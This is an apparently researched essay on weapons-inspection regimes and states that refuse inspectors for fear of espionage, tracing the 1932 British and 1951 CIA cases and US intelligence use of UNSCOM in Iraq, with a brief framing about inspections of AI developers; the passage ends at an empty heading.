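# Refusing Inspectors for Fear of Espionage: Iraq, Iran and the Design of AI Inspections

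## Why a state with nothing to hide might refuse an inspector

Agreements to limit or give up weapons often allow inspectors from an international body, or from the other side, to enter a state's territory and check that it is keeping the rules. The state being inspected, called the host state, sometimes turns inspectors away, holds them at the gate or keeps them out of particular buildings, and outsiders then have to decide why. The host state may be hiding a violation. It may also be keeping the rules but fear that the inspectors will carry away secrets unrelated to the agreement. A refusal for this second reason is a protective refusal.

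A state that refuses inspectors to protect legitimate secrets looks the same from outside as one that refuses them to hide a violation. Other states may therefore punish or attack a state that has complied, or excuse a refusal that gives a violator more time. Proposals for international checks on AI developers face the same difficulty, because a rival state could gain a lot from seeing how a leading developer builds its systems.

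### How an international inspection works

An inspection starts from a promise and a declaration by the state. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq promised the UN Security Council that it would give up its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, declare what it had, and let inspectors check on site. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried out the inspections from 1991 to 1998. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a narrower and more routine task in most countries. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none of it goes into bombs. Much of this work is bookkeeping, in which inspectors compare the state's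 records with their own measurements and report how much material they cannot account for.

The United Nations lists 20 UNSCOM commissioners besides the chairman, from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. But for its working staff, UNSCOM relied mainly on people whom national governments seconded and paid, as the United Nations (2000) acknowledged in the organisational plan for UNMOVIC. Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament, shows that since 1991 the Foreign Office had supplied 286 people to the UN and IAEA inspectors in Iraq, besides 14 of its own employees. It recruited them from the armed forces, other ministries, industry and universities, and in most cases it paid them. An inspectorate wants such people because they know what weapons work looks like, but their employers at home would also like to hear what they saw.

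The UN tried to cut that tie when it created UNMOVIC. Most inspectors were to be UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government, and the chairman had to approve any expert who came free of charge. A small part of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work, according to the United Nations' *UNMOVIC* fact page. The change somewhat reduced what governments knew about the staff. UNMOVIC had no duty to tell London whom it hired, and in a later answer in Hansard a British minister could say only that, as far as the government was aware, seven Britons worked there full-time.

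It is harder to keep governments out of an inspectorate's equipment than out of its payroll. RFE/RL (2001) reported that most of UNSCOM's monitoring equipment had become obsolete and that UNMOVIC was looking to buy new sensors or acquire them from governments. A host state that cannot take such a device apart has to trust whoever supplied it. The IAEA also sometimes relies on its richer members. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States gave extra money for charter flights that carried 78 inspectors and technical staff to four countries. Paying for a flight does not give a government access to secrets, but the governments that can afford to help an inspectorate are often the ones most interested in what it finds.

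How much inspectors may see depends on the terms of the inspection. The terms for Iraq were about as broad as possible. UNMOVIC could arrive anywhere in the country without notice, interview officials, examine documents, take photographs from the ground and the air, fly its own aeroplanes and helicopters, and send samples abroad for analysis. Ordinary IAEA safeguards give inspectors much less access. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors may ask only for the minimum information they need, and they concentrate their measurements and instruments on strategic points in the flow of nuclear material. If a state regards a plant's design as especially sensitive, it can ask inspectors to study the drawings on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access and information. The Congressional Research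 Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* lists short-notice inspections, the collection of environmental samples, and declarations that cover everything from uranium mines to research.

Inspectors then pass on their findings. UNMOVIC's chairman reported to the Security Council every three months and could bring it urgent matters in between. The IAEA has a stricter rule. It may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, but it may give specific information to staff who need it for their work and to its Board of Governors, on which member states sit. Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA contains the same duty to protect commercial, industrial and other confidential information.

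These rules govern reports and files. They do less to control what an inspector remembers, tells a former colleague, or collects with a device the host state doesn't know about. Press reports in 1999 described a leak of the last kind, saying that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop in Iraq.

### What inspectors learn besides

Collateral information is anything inspectors learn beyond whether the host state is keeping the rules. The term comes from American intelligence analysts of the early Cold War. In the online appendix to an article on arms control, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate that used it for facts about economic conditions, weapon quality, training standards and equipment upkeep. Inspectors would notice all of these while counting something else.

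Collateral information can hurt a host state in several ways, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- **Targets for attack.** An inspector who has walked round a base knows where things are. American analysts concluded in 1963 that the Soviet Union's main worry about inspection was military: access to its territory might reveal more targets and improve the chances of a first strike against its nuclear forces.
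- **Military or technical secrets.** In the 1980s one Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the United States wanted to ban, and the SS-25, which would stay legal and looked much like it. Anyone who examined every missile that left the factory in order to find the first would have learned a great deal about the second.
- **The security of the ruler.** Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so a thorough inspectorate had to see them. He also lived in them, and a visit could show how his guards protected him.
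- **Hidden weakness.** Inspectors may find that the host state has far less than others suppose.

Hidden weakness differs from the other motives and is the most likely to mislead outsiders. Unlike a cheat, which refuses inspectors because they would find too many weapons, a weak state refuses because they would find too few. The more completely it has disarmed, the stronger its motive to keep them out.

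### Britain in 1932 and the United States in 1951

Britain was in that position between the world wars. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) examine the Cabinet papers. The great powers had limited battleships without any inspection, because a battleship takes years to build in an open yard, where spies and reporters would notice it. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and France would accept no limits on land or air forces without inspectors.

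The Admiralty objected in a 1932 memorandum that some British stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", and that the country could tolerate this only as long as others did not know. It added that disclosing how much of certain materials Britain held might also reveal parts of its defence plans. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

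British ministers resisted inspection partly to keep France, as well as Germany, from learning how weak Britain was. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Treaty of Locarno, and French officials who saw the stocks would have reason to doubt that the guarantee was worth anything. American officials similarly feared that visits would give away more information than they brought in, and in particular that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

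Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance for the failure of the interwar attempts at general disarmament. That may put too much weight on one cause, but the internal British papers are good evidence that the fear was real. Officials wrote them for colleagues, and had little reason to invent an empty arsenal as a diplomatic excuse when writing to their own Cabinet.

The American document, the CIA's 1951 *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, is more systematic. It considers a scheme under which the United States and the Soviet Union would each declare all their forces, including atomic weapons, and let the other side verify the count in stages. Although it starts from the conviction that Moscow would enter and carry out any such agreement in bad faith, it examines which side would learn more rather than demanding the widest possible access,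 and its answer changes with the stage of the scheme.

Inspections could favor the United States at first. The Soviet Union already knew far more about America than America knew about it, so even a simple count would teach the Americans more than the Soviets. The risk that inspections would favor the Soviet Union grew in later stages, because inspectors would come closer to American technology. In atomic research, according to passages Coe and Vaynman quote, the Soviet Union stood to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection.

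The analysts therefore recommended releasing the least sensitive information first and leaving out research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. Inspectors should verify numbers, types and sizes as freely as possible within those limits, but keep away from technical specifications and performance data. Each step should happen in both countries at the same time. The CIA knew that American inspectors would also learn less about the Soviet Union under these limits. It also doubted its own plan, because it thought that keeping Soviet inspectors from learning things ahead of schedule would be extremely difficult.

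The estimate shows that the motive for these limits was not to hide weapons, but if the United States had proposed them, a suspicious Soviet official could easily have thought it was. The worry persisted in 1984, when the United States was preparing its position for a ban on chemical weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense favoured unimpeded access to all military and government-owned facilities. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that a mere complaint would then oblige the United States to open sensitive sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

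### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman call the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off. For an agreement to work, inspectors must see enough that they would probably catch a cheat, or the inspecting state will not trust the agreement. But they must not see so much that the inspecting state would do better to use what it has learned, by attacking or by building weapons to match, than to keep its side of the bargain. A middle range of access sometimes meets both conditions. But if any access wide enough to prove compliance would also endanger the host state, no agreement is possible, even if neither side wants to cheat.

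How bad the problem is depends on how hard the forbidden activity is to spot and what else lies nearby. Plants that produce the explosive material for a nuclear bomb tend to be large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without roaming the country. Turning finished material into a bomb is small, quick work that a state could do at many military bases and pass off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to enter those bases to rule it out. Access to a military site in a closed state may also reveal the quality of other weapons, the extent of corruption, or discontent among the officers, while a civilian firm's plant in a country with a free press exposes little beyond what outsiders can already read.

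Not every failed agreement fits this account. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, above all on hawks who would reject any treaty they thought the other side could evade. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks are an obstacle only because the trade-off rules out inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, each side could accept as much inspection as the other side's hawks wanted. This reply applies only to governments that want a deal, and Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the great powers currently lack even the basic willingness to strike one. Such a government may refuse inspectors for reasons that have little to do with cheating or espionage.

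### Sincere, well founded, excusable

When a host state says it is keeping inspectors out because they might spy, whether the excuse is "genuine" involves three separate questions, which people tend to argue about as if they were one.

The first question is whether the host state believes what it says. Internal papers such as those of 1932 and 1951 are the best evidence, but they usually become public decades too late. Public statements are much weaker evidence, since a cheating state would make the same ones. Soviet negotiators in the Cold War test-ban talks called mandatory inspection espionage, but it is difficult to say how far they meant it because few internal Soviet records are available. The demand for access can also be insincere. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have thought safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union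 would refuse and take the blame.

A sincere fear can still be mistaken, so judging whether it is well founded takes separate evidence about who the inspectors are, whom they answer to, and what an enemy could do with what they see. In the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership changed its mind and concluded that its generals resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. It also concluded that the proposed inspections might embarrass the armed forces but would hardly alter the balance of power. In the British case, nobody learned whether the fear was justified, because the inspections never took place.

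Whether fear of espionage excuses a refusal depends on the inspection agreement. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the agency needs the host state's consent to each inspector it appoints, and must propose another if the state objects. A state can therefore keep out a person it suspects of spying without breaking any rule, but if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General may take the matter to the Board of Governors. Iraq had no comparable freedom on paper. The Security Council required "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access", so a refusal was a breach even if Iraq's fear was sincere and correct. The Council, where the United States had a permanent seat, also judged Iraq's refusals.

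## How US intelligence used the UN inspectors in Iraq

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM was spying for the United States, and American newspapers reported between January and March 1999 that this was at least partly true. They described two ways of eavesdropping on Iraq under cover of the inspections. In the first, which UNSCOM's leaders approved, inspectors recorded the radio traffic of security units they suspected of hiding weapons. In the second, according to the Washington Post, American technicians built antennas into the relay stations for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras and kept this secret from UNSCOM's leaders.

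### An inspectorate that borrowed its experts

Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 created UNSCOM and let it choose sites to inspect beyond those Iraq declared. The commission's chairman had full executive power and reported directly to the Security Council rather than to the UN Secretary-General. In *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who first held the post, calls this arrangement unique in UN history. The commission's findings mattered greatly to Iraq because the ban on its oil exports would end only when the Council decided that Iraq had disarmed.

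UNSCOM had no intelligence section, and governments already paid most of its staff. In 1992 it asked member states to help track Iraq's chemical and biological work. The US Air Force lent it a U-2 spy plane and crew, according to TIME, and the United States gave it detailed satellite photographs. About 40 countries contributed people or equipment, including a senior KGB officer from Russia. Vest and Madsen (1999) assert in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* that France and Russia, which hoped to do business with Iraq, also used inspectors as spies, but they name no source.

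UNSCOM tried to make its inspectors answer to it alone. Ekéus told the Boston Globe that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to reveal their findings to their governments or the public (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). When American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington in 1991, he objected and, by his own account, stopped the practice.

The US government seems to have interpreted the promise more loosely. Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post of 2 March, quotes a high-ranking official who told six reporters that January that the Americans on the teams worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but that Washington of course debriefed them afterwards. A debriefing needs no hidden equipment, and UNSCOM had little chance of detecting one.

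### Shake the Tree

For its first four years UNSCOM did not understand how Iraq kept ahead of the inspectors. In 1995 Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, a relative of Saddam Hussein by marriage, defected to Jordan and described the system in detail. He told the CIA that it was run by the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, both of which also guarded Saddam.

Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and UNSCOM inspector, proposed listening to them. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, Washington Post, 8 January 1999) gives the fullest account of what followed. On a trip to Israel in 1995, Ritter asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners that could tune to any frequency and for recorders that inspectors could carry. (Lynch's sources said instead that the United States had supplied scanners.) Ekéus approved the plan, and the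 first of what he called "special collection missions" went ahead in early 1996.

Inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq in backpacks. They worked out which frequencies the security units used and recorded the traffic. The messages were in code, so UNSCOM had the recordings delivered by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, who decoded and translated them. Some contained warnings that inspectors were heading to a weapons site, with instructions to hide forbidden material. UNSCOM could read these warnings only after the inspection was over, so the transcripts helped it understand Iraq's methods but not catch anyone hiding material.

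The operation's code name was Shake the Tree. Gellman (1999) explains in the Post of 6 January that UNSCOM timed inspections to coincide with the surveillance, so that Washington could watch and listen as the Iraqis moved contraband.

Even in this first period, when UNSCOM controlled the collection, it did not control the results. In September 1996 Ekéus handed John Deutch, the director of the CIA, a memo complaining that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January and had been denied the data. Ritter later said that when his team learned anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". He could promise that only for UNSCOM's own files, because the governments that did the decoding saw the contents first and could keep what they liked.

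By the end of 1997 the arrangement was under strain. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, worried about what would happen to an inspector if the Iraqis found a recorder on him. The British analysts were tired of going through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99 per cent of which was useless, according to TIME.

The United States took over in March 1998. Its agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic receivers disguised as harmless objects. These tracked only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. A satellite relay carried the signals to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where computers searched them for key words. Press accounts conflict on who installed the receivers. Vest and Madsen point out that the New York Times wrote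 of a single CIA spy, TIME of several military intelligence officers and the Wall Street Journal of an NSA device.

After the takeover, Washington allowed only two people at UNSCOM, Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to receive the intercepts. Israel's decoding unit had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. Ritter resigned that August and said UNSCOM had received no briefings from the new system. US officials answered that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM, in part because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had given classified information to Israel. They also said they passed on everything relevant to disarmament. UNSCOM couldn't check this, and at one point its officials were so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and look at the raw material.

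American officials and Ritter also gave different reasons for the takeover. The officials said it removed the danger to inspectors, while Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to have the material to itself. He told Vest and Madsen that the British left because the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. According to Ritter, an Australian specialist whom UNSCOM sent to Baghdad in July 1998 told him within weeks that he was running a massive intelligence operation that did not match UNSCOM's task.

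Ritter had quarrelled with Washington and had a book coming out, so his account should be read with some caution. But Ekéus's memo shows that UNSCOM was complaining about withheld data two years before Ritter resigned.

### The same units on the same frequencies

Shake the Tree is hard to classify as either disarmament work or espionage against Saddam, because the same recordings served both. The men who hid weapons material also protected the president, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Nobody could tell which job a message concerned until an analyst decoded it. Ekéus said he explained this to members of the Security Council in early 1997 and told them that a search for weapons might also produce information that would help someone track Saddam.

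That possibility mattered because the US government wanted Saddam overthrown. Vest and Madsen, drawing on a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, describe two failed CIA attempts to bring this about. Iraqi counter-intelligence broke up one of them in June 1996, a few months after the scanner missions began.

American officials cited the overlap in their defence, saying that any information about the regime was a bonus and that Iraq was to blame for giving both jobs to the same units. This defence is reasonable for the missions of 1996 and 1997, when UNSCOM decided what to record and was looking for weapons. It is weaker for the period from March 1998, when the NSA chose the frequencies according to its own interests and decided which parts of the recordings UNSCOM would see. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that Washington kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam,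 although they said it had turned out to be of little use.

### Antennas in the camera relays

The second channel had no such overlap with UNSCOM's work. Gellman disclosed it in the Post on 2 March 1999, citing US government employees and documents. It used UNSCOM's cameras in Iraqi arms plants and research laboratories. The camera system dated from May 1993 and grew to cover more than 300 sites. At first the cameras recorded on tapes, which inspectors drove out from Baghdad to collect. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, so inspectors could see a distant plant almost immediately.

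According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They equipped the relays with hidden antennas that could intercept microwave transmissions, and they put some relays near important junctions in the Iraqi army's communications network. A microwave link typically sends a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, which is difficult to intercept from an aircraft or satellite. The camera relays gave the technicians an excuse to put equipment much closer to the beams.

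They picked up ordinary military communications between commanders and their infantry and armoured units. American war planners valued these, but they had almost nothing to do with forbidden weapons. One inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

The main designer was an engineer from US military intelligence, who made repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that he repeatedly clashed with its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force. Washington eventually recalled Moore. At least two other technicians lent by the United States for the cameras worked for the CIA's clandestine service. The Americans told neither Ekéus nor Butler. Gellman's sources said that the CIA did inform Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters would not interfere. Duelfer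 did not return the Post's calls.

The United States already had access to the scanner recordings, but UNSCOM could have changed or ended that operation at any time. An American official told Gellman, "We did not want to rely on a multinational body".

Ekéus did not believe the report. He said that the relay stations stood outdoors under full Iraqi control, and that Iraqi counter-intelligence agents were taking them apart all the time and would have noticed any part not needed for sending video to Baghdad. His objection is serious because he knew the system well, but he also had reason to hope that the story was false, since the stations went up while he was in charge. The strength of his objection depends on how well the designer disguised his work. A relay station already contains antennas and radio parts, so an extra one would be harder to recognise there than in a camera or a filing cabinet.

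Gellman also reported that some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio transmission from the ground when U-2 planes were overhead, and could not find the source. He wrote that an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions too, and suggested to Tehran that the Americans were running an eavesdropping operation from the UN's headquarters in the city. The British intercepted the agent's message, and in May 1997 Britain's signals intelligence agency asked the NSA for an explanation but did not get one. If these accounts are accurate, secret transmissions from UNSCOM's premises were likely, but the accounts do not settle whether there were antennas in the relays. They are also not fully independent support, because they reached the public through the same newspaper report.

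### The disclosures of January to March 1999

The Post had reported on Shake the Tree as early as 12 October 1998, but it left out operational details after US officials said publishing them would damage national security. By January 1999 the inspectors had left Iraq. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and UNSCOM had pulled out its remaining staff just before American and British air strikes in December.

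On 6 January, Gellman reported in the Post, citing unnamed confidants of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, that Annan had obtained what he regarded as convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi regime. The same day, Lynch reported in the Boston Globe, citing American and UN officials, that US intelligence had worked under UN cover to penetrate Iraq's security services and track Saddam's movements. The administration publicly declined to address the charges, but its officials privately acknowledged the operation to Lynch.

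The same day, Annan's spokesman told reporters that the Secretary-General had "no evidence of any kind" and "only rumours", according to the United Nations (1999) record of the briefing. He added that supervising UNSCOM was the Security Council's job and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations to Annan. Butler told a news conference that day that UNSCOM had never spied for anybody or helped others to do so.

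The State Department's denial was narrower. Its spokesman, James Rubin, said that the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also gave Washington a good deal of information about Saddam's security.

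Annan's statement is weak evidence either way. Some of his advisers admitted to Gellman that he was sharing his concerns partly to press Butler to resign, and his denial may also have had a political purpose. Rubin said that Annan had telephoned Secretary of State Madeleine Albright to support Butler. But *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult* (Lynch, 1999) cites an anonymous American official who said that Albright had made the call and had "read him the riot act" before Annan issued his denial.

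The American position changed within a day. The New York Times of 7 January, quoted in Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness a Bloody Media Game*, reported US officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Annan's spokesman told reporters that day that unnamed officials were still not a firm enough basis for a judgement, according to the United Nations summary of the briefing. US officials confirmed the radio monitoring the same day, to show that its purpose had been to help UNSCOM, and the Post reported the confirmation on 8 January. The administration said that it had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request and that UN resolutions called on states to assist with intelligence, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

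Butler also conceded that intelligence gathered by his team might have passed secretly to the United States, though he denied any part in it (Riley, 1999, *Now Butler Admits UN May Have Fed Iraqi Secrets to US*, Sydney Morning Herald, 9 January). He could hardly have said less, since he was one of the two people at UNSCOM who received the intercepts that Washington chose to return. On 4 February he announced that he would not ask for another term.

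As late as 23 February, a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only for Saddam's propaganda. When Gellman asked about the camera relays for his report, published a week later, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department declined to repeat any categorical denial. Rubin said he could neither confirm nor deny it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House spokesman David Leavy said that everything the United States had done was to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether it had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge.

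Annan said on 2 March that he had no direct knowledge of the matter, and he left it to the Security Council to draw lessons. Butler's spokesman said the chairman knew nothing about it. According to his associates, Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had "been played for suckers".

The US government therefore confirmed that the first channel existed and that it had kept some of the results. Accounts of how much it kept, and of whether it cut off UNSCOM or only Ritter, come from unnamed officials and Ritter himself. The evidence for the camera relays comes entirely from Gellman's anonymous sources and the documents they described or showed to him. The refusal to comment proves little, since governments routinely refuse to discuss secret operations. But the Post said it withheld the names of the engineer and two CIA technicians at the US government's request. That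 request suggests that the three men existed and had secret jobs, though it does not show what they built.

### Did the inspections help to choose bombing targets?

The official aim of Operation Desert Fox, the air strikes of 16 to 19 December 1998, was to weaken Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and to threaten its neighbours. Arkin (1999) examined the target list in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose*, published in the Post on 17 January, and concluded that the main target was the regime. The planners had divided the list's 100 targets into seven categories.

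| Category | Targets | Hit |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control (palaces, ministries, party and intelligence headquarters) | 20 | 18 |
| WMD industry and production | 12 | 12 |
| WMD security (headquarters and barracks of the units that guarded Saddam) | 18 | 18 |
| Republican Guards | 9 | 9 |
| Economic | 1 | 1 |
| Airfields | 6 | 5 |
| Air defences | 34 | 24 |

The third category of targets was ambiguous in the same way as the eavesdropping. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard both hid weapons and protected Saddam, so planners could classify an attack on his bodyguards as disarmament. American and allied aircraft had hit only two installations connected with his protection in 1991, but such places made up a fifth of the target list in 1998, and the planners knew which battalion occupied which barracks.

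Arkin says they owed much of this knowledge to UNSCOM. Its staff prepared a folder on each building or office they meant to inspect, and these became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used in December. General Anthony Zinni, the American commander in the region, had insisted on bombing only sites that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty, so such files would have been particularly useful. Arkin relied on the target list and on nearly a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning, but he does not name them or quote from a folder.

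Other reports are more cautious. Lynch wrote on 6 January that it was unclear whether the United States had used the intercepts to select targets, though he noted that the bombers had struck several organisations that UNSCOM was watching and the home of the man who ran both the concealment and Saddam's security. Arms Control Today later went further than Lynch, summarising the January reports as saying that the information had helped with targeting. American officials conceded to TIME that the NSA's devices had recorded details of possible targets, but said this helped only moderately because the United States had so many other sources in Iraq. The Los Angeles Times' *Furor Expected Over Report on Iraq Inspectors* reports that Annan asked Butler after the strikes whether UNSCOM had helped to select targets, and Butler said it had not.

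Ten days before his article, Arkin had told the Globe that it was "pure fantasy" to rely on such intercepts to hit a target in a city the size of Baghdad. The two statements are compatible because an intercepted conversation is a poor guide to where Saddam will be when a missile lands, but an inspection file can identify a fixed target such as a headquarters.

The inspections probably helped the planners, but nobody has shown that the eavesdropping contributed much. Inspectors could have learned much of what was in the folders on ordinary visits, and Washington could have obtained it from the Americans it debriefed. Butler may also have been telling the truth, since UNSCOM's files could have helped those who chose the targets even if UNSCOM chose none itself.

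### What Iraq had alleged

Iraq had long called UNSCOM "a den of American spies", as Deen (1999) notes in *United Nations* when describing the January reports. US officials confirmed part of this charge when they acknowledged that intelligence officers had served on the teams. If Gellman's report on the relays is correct, Iraq was also right that the United States used the inspections to learn about matters unrelated to forbidden weapons, because the Americans were listening to the regular army, which the disarmament terms did not restrict.

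The evidence is weaker for the charge that UNSCOM itself was an American instrument. Its leaders approved the scanners to find weapons, objected when Washington kept the data and, by Gellman's account, were deceived about the relays. A graver claim, that inspections gave cover to a coup attempt, remains unproven. Ritter wrote in his book that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with an inspection team during the attempt of June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News reported that the New York Times, which had seen the book's proofs, found that he did not give evidence for all his claims.

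The spying did not clear Iraq of obstructing the inspectors. If officials described them correctly, the intercepted orders to hide material before a visit are evidence of concealment, whatever Iraq was trying to protect. Gellman concluded that both of the accounts that had competed throughout the 1990s were true: Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, and the United States was using them to spy.

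### Why officials thought the risk worth running

American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting an international inspectorate, but went ahead because the stakes in the conflict with Iraq were so high and discovery seemed so unlikely. Even at the time, there was reason to doubt that the operation would stay secret. By May 1997, little more than a year after the relays began operating, the Iranians and the British had both noticed signs of an American operation, and the British had asked the NSA about it. Discovery also mostly harmed UNSCOM and any inspectorate that came after it, rather than the officials who ran the operation.

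UNSCOM had already left Iraq in December 1998 when the reports of US spying appeared in January 1999, but the reports made it harder to restart inspections. Officials and diplomats at the UN said that month that the reports had reduced the inspection system's chances of survival, according to Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*. In March, a UN panel recommended that monitoring continue and advised using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

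Rubin argued that the damage would not spread to other arms control agreements. He said Iraq was a unique case because the Security Council had imposed inspections on it, while other agreements are voluntary. But that difference gives more reason for concern, since a state that fears spies can decline to join a voluntary agreement. When reporters asked Annan about this on 2 March, he said that such allegations would make future disarmament efforts difficult "if governments believe that this kind of thing can happen" (United Nations, 1999).

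## What Iraq was protecting, and how its refusals were read

Iraq's charge that the inspectors were spying was partly true, but that does not show that Iraq obstructed them because it feared spies. Evidence about its motives was poor until the invasion of 2003, when the invading forces captured government records, including Saddam Hussein's recordings of meetings with his advisers. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, also questioned his ministers in prison. The group found no stockpiles. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of its report on Saddam's aims, it concluded that Iraq had lost nearly all of its forbidden capability in 1991.

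For several years Iraq concealed much of its past nuclear and biological work, and it did not admit to having loaded biological agents into weapons until Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995. Its continued obstruction after that is harder to explain, because there was little left to find.

### The guards and the palaces

The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that in the late 1990s Iraq was shielding the organisations that kept Saddam in power. Coe and Vaynman base much of their account of Iraq on his evidence. They report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or to premises of the Special Security Organization, which had hidden weapons material and also guarded Saddam. Iraq also bargained hardest over these places. It tolerated much elsewhere, including UNSCOM's cameras. A government with a secret weapons programme would have had more reason to object to cameras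 in its laboratories than to visitors at a barracks.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because UNSCOM chose the sites. After Kamel's defection, it began to investigate how Iraq concealed things and asked to visit more military buildings and palaces. Iraq could refuse entry only where inspectors sought it, which now included the premises of Saddam's guards. A government hiding banned weapons would have refused entry to the same buildings. However, later evidence that those buildings no longer held much favours Koblentz. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on the captured records, quotes a CIA study which found that major concealment operations had probably ended in 1995.

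The recordings are more direct evidence of motive. In them, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime's internal security. Like the British ministers of 1932, they were talking among themselves and had little reason to invent a fear for foreigners. But Saddam's aides were afraid of him and were unlikely to dismiss concerns about his safety. American archivists catalogued one recording, probably from 13 June 1996, as a discussion of both the inspections and how the United States intended to prolong the economic sanctions.

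Saddam also had good reason to fear being overthrown. The United States was supporting Iraqis who wanted to remove him, and this was publicly known. American newspapers reported in February 1992 that Congress had heard of a plan for a coup, and in September 1996 that the CIA had spent $100 million on its operation against him. Coe and Vaynman point out that Washington could give his domestic enemies whatever inspectors learned about his protection. They also repeat reports that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that the United States supported the plots.

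### Bargaining over the presidential sites

The palaces caused the worst disputes. In June 1996, after several stand-offs, Rolf Ekéus agreed that only a small team would enter any site that Iraq declared sensitive, and Iraq promised to let that team in without delay. But in the autumn of 1997 Iraq expelled the American inspectors and declared the presidential sites off limits. The United States prepared air strikes, and in February 1998 Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and signed a memorandum under which Iraq would open eight presidential sites if senior diplomats accompanied the inspectors.

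Inspectors toured all eight that spring. They found no forbidden weapons and hardly any documents or computers, because Iraq had emptied the buildings beforehand. Iraq would have had reason to remove papers whether it was hiding weapons records or protecting its ruler by concealing how his guards worked. The visits therefore spared Iraq some embarrassment, but the Security Council learned very little from them.

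Conservatives in Washington thought such bargains gave away too much. In 2002, the Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* objected that Iraq had renegotiated the rules until they no longer worked, and urged the United States not to let Iraq keep the restrictions it had won.

### Rival explanations

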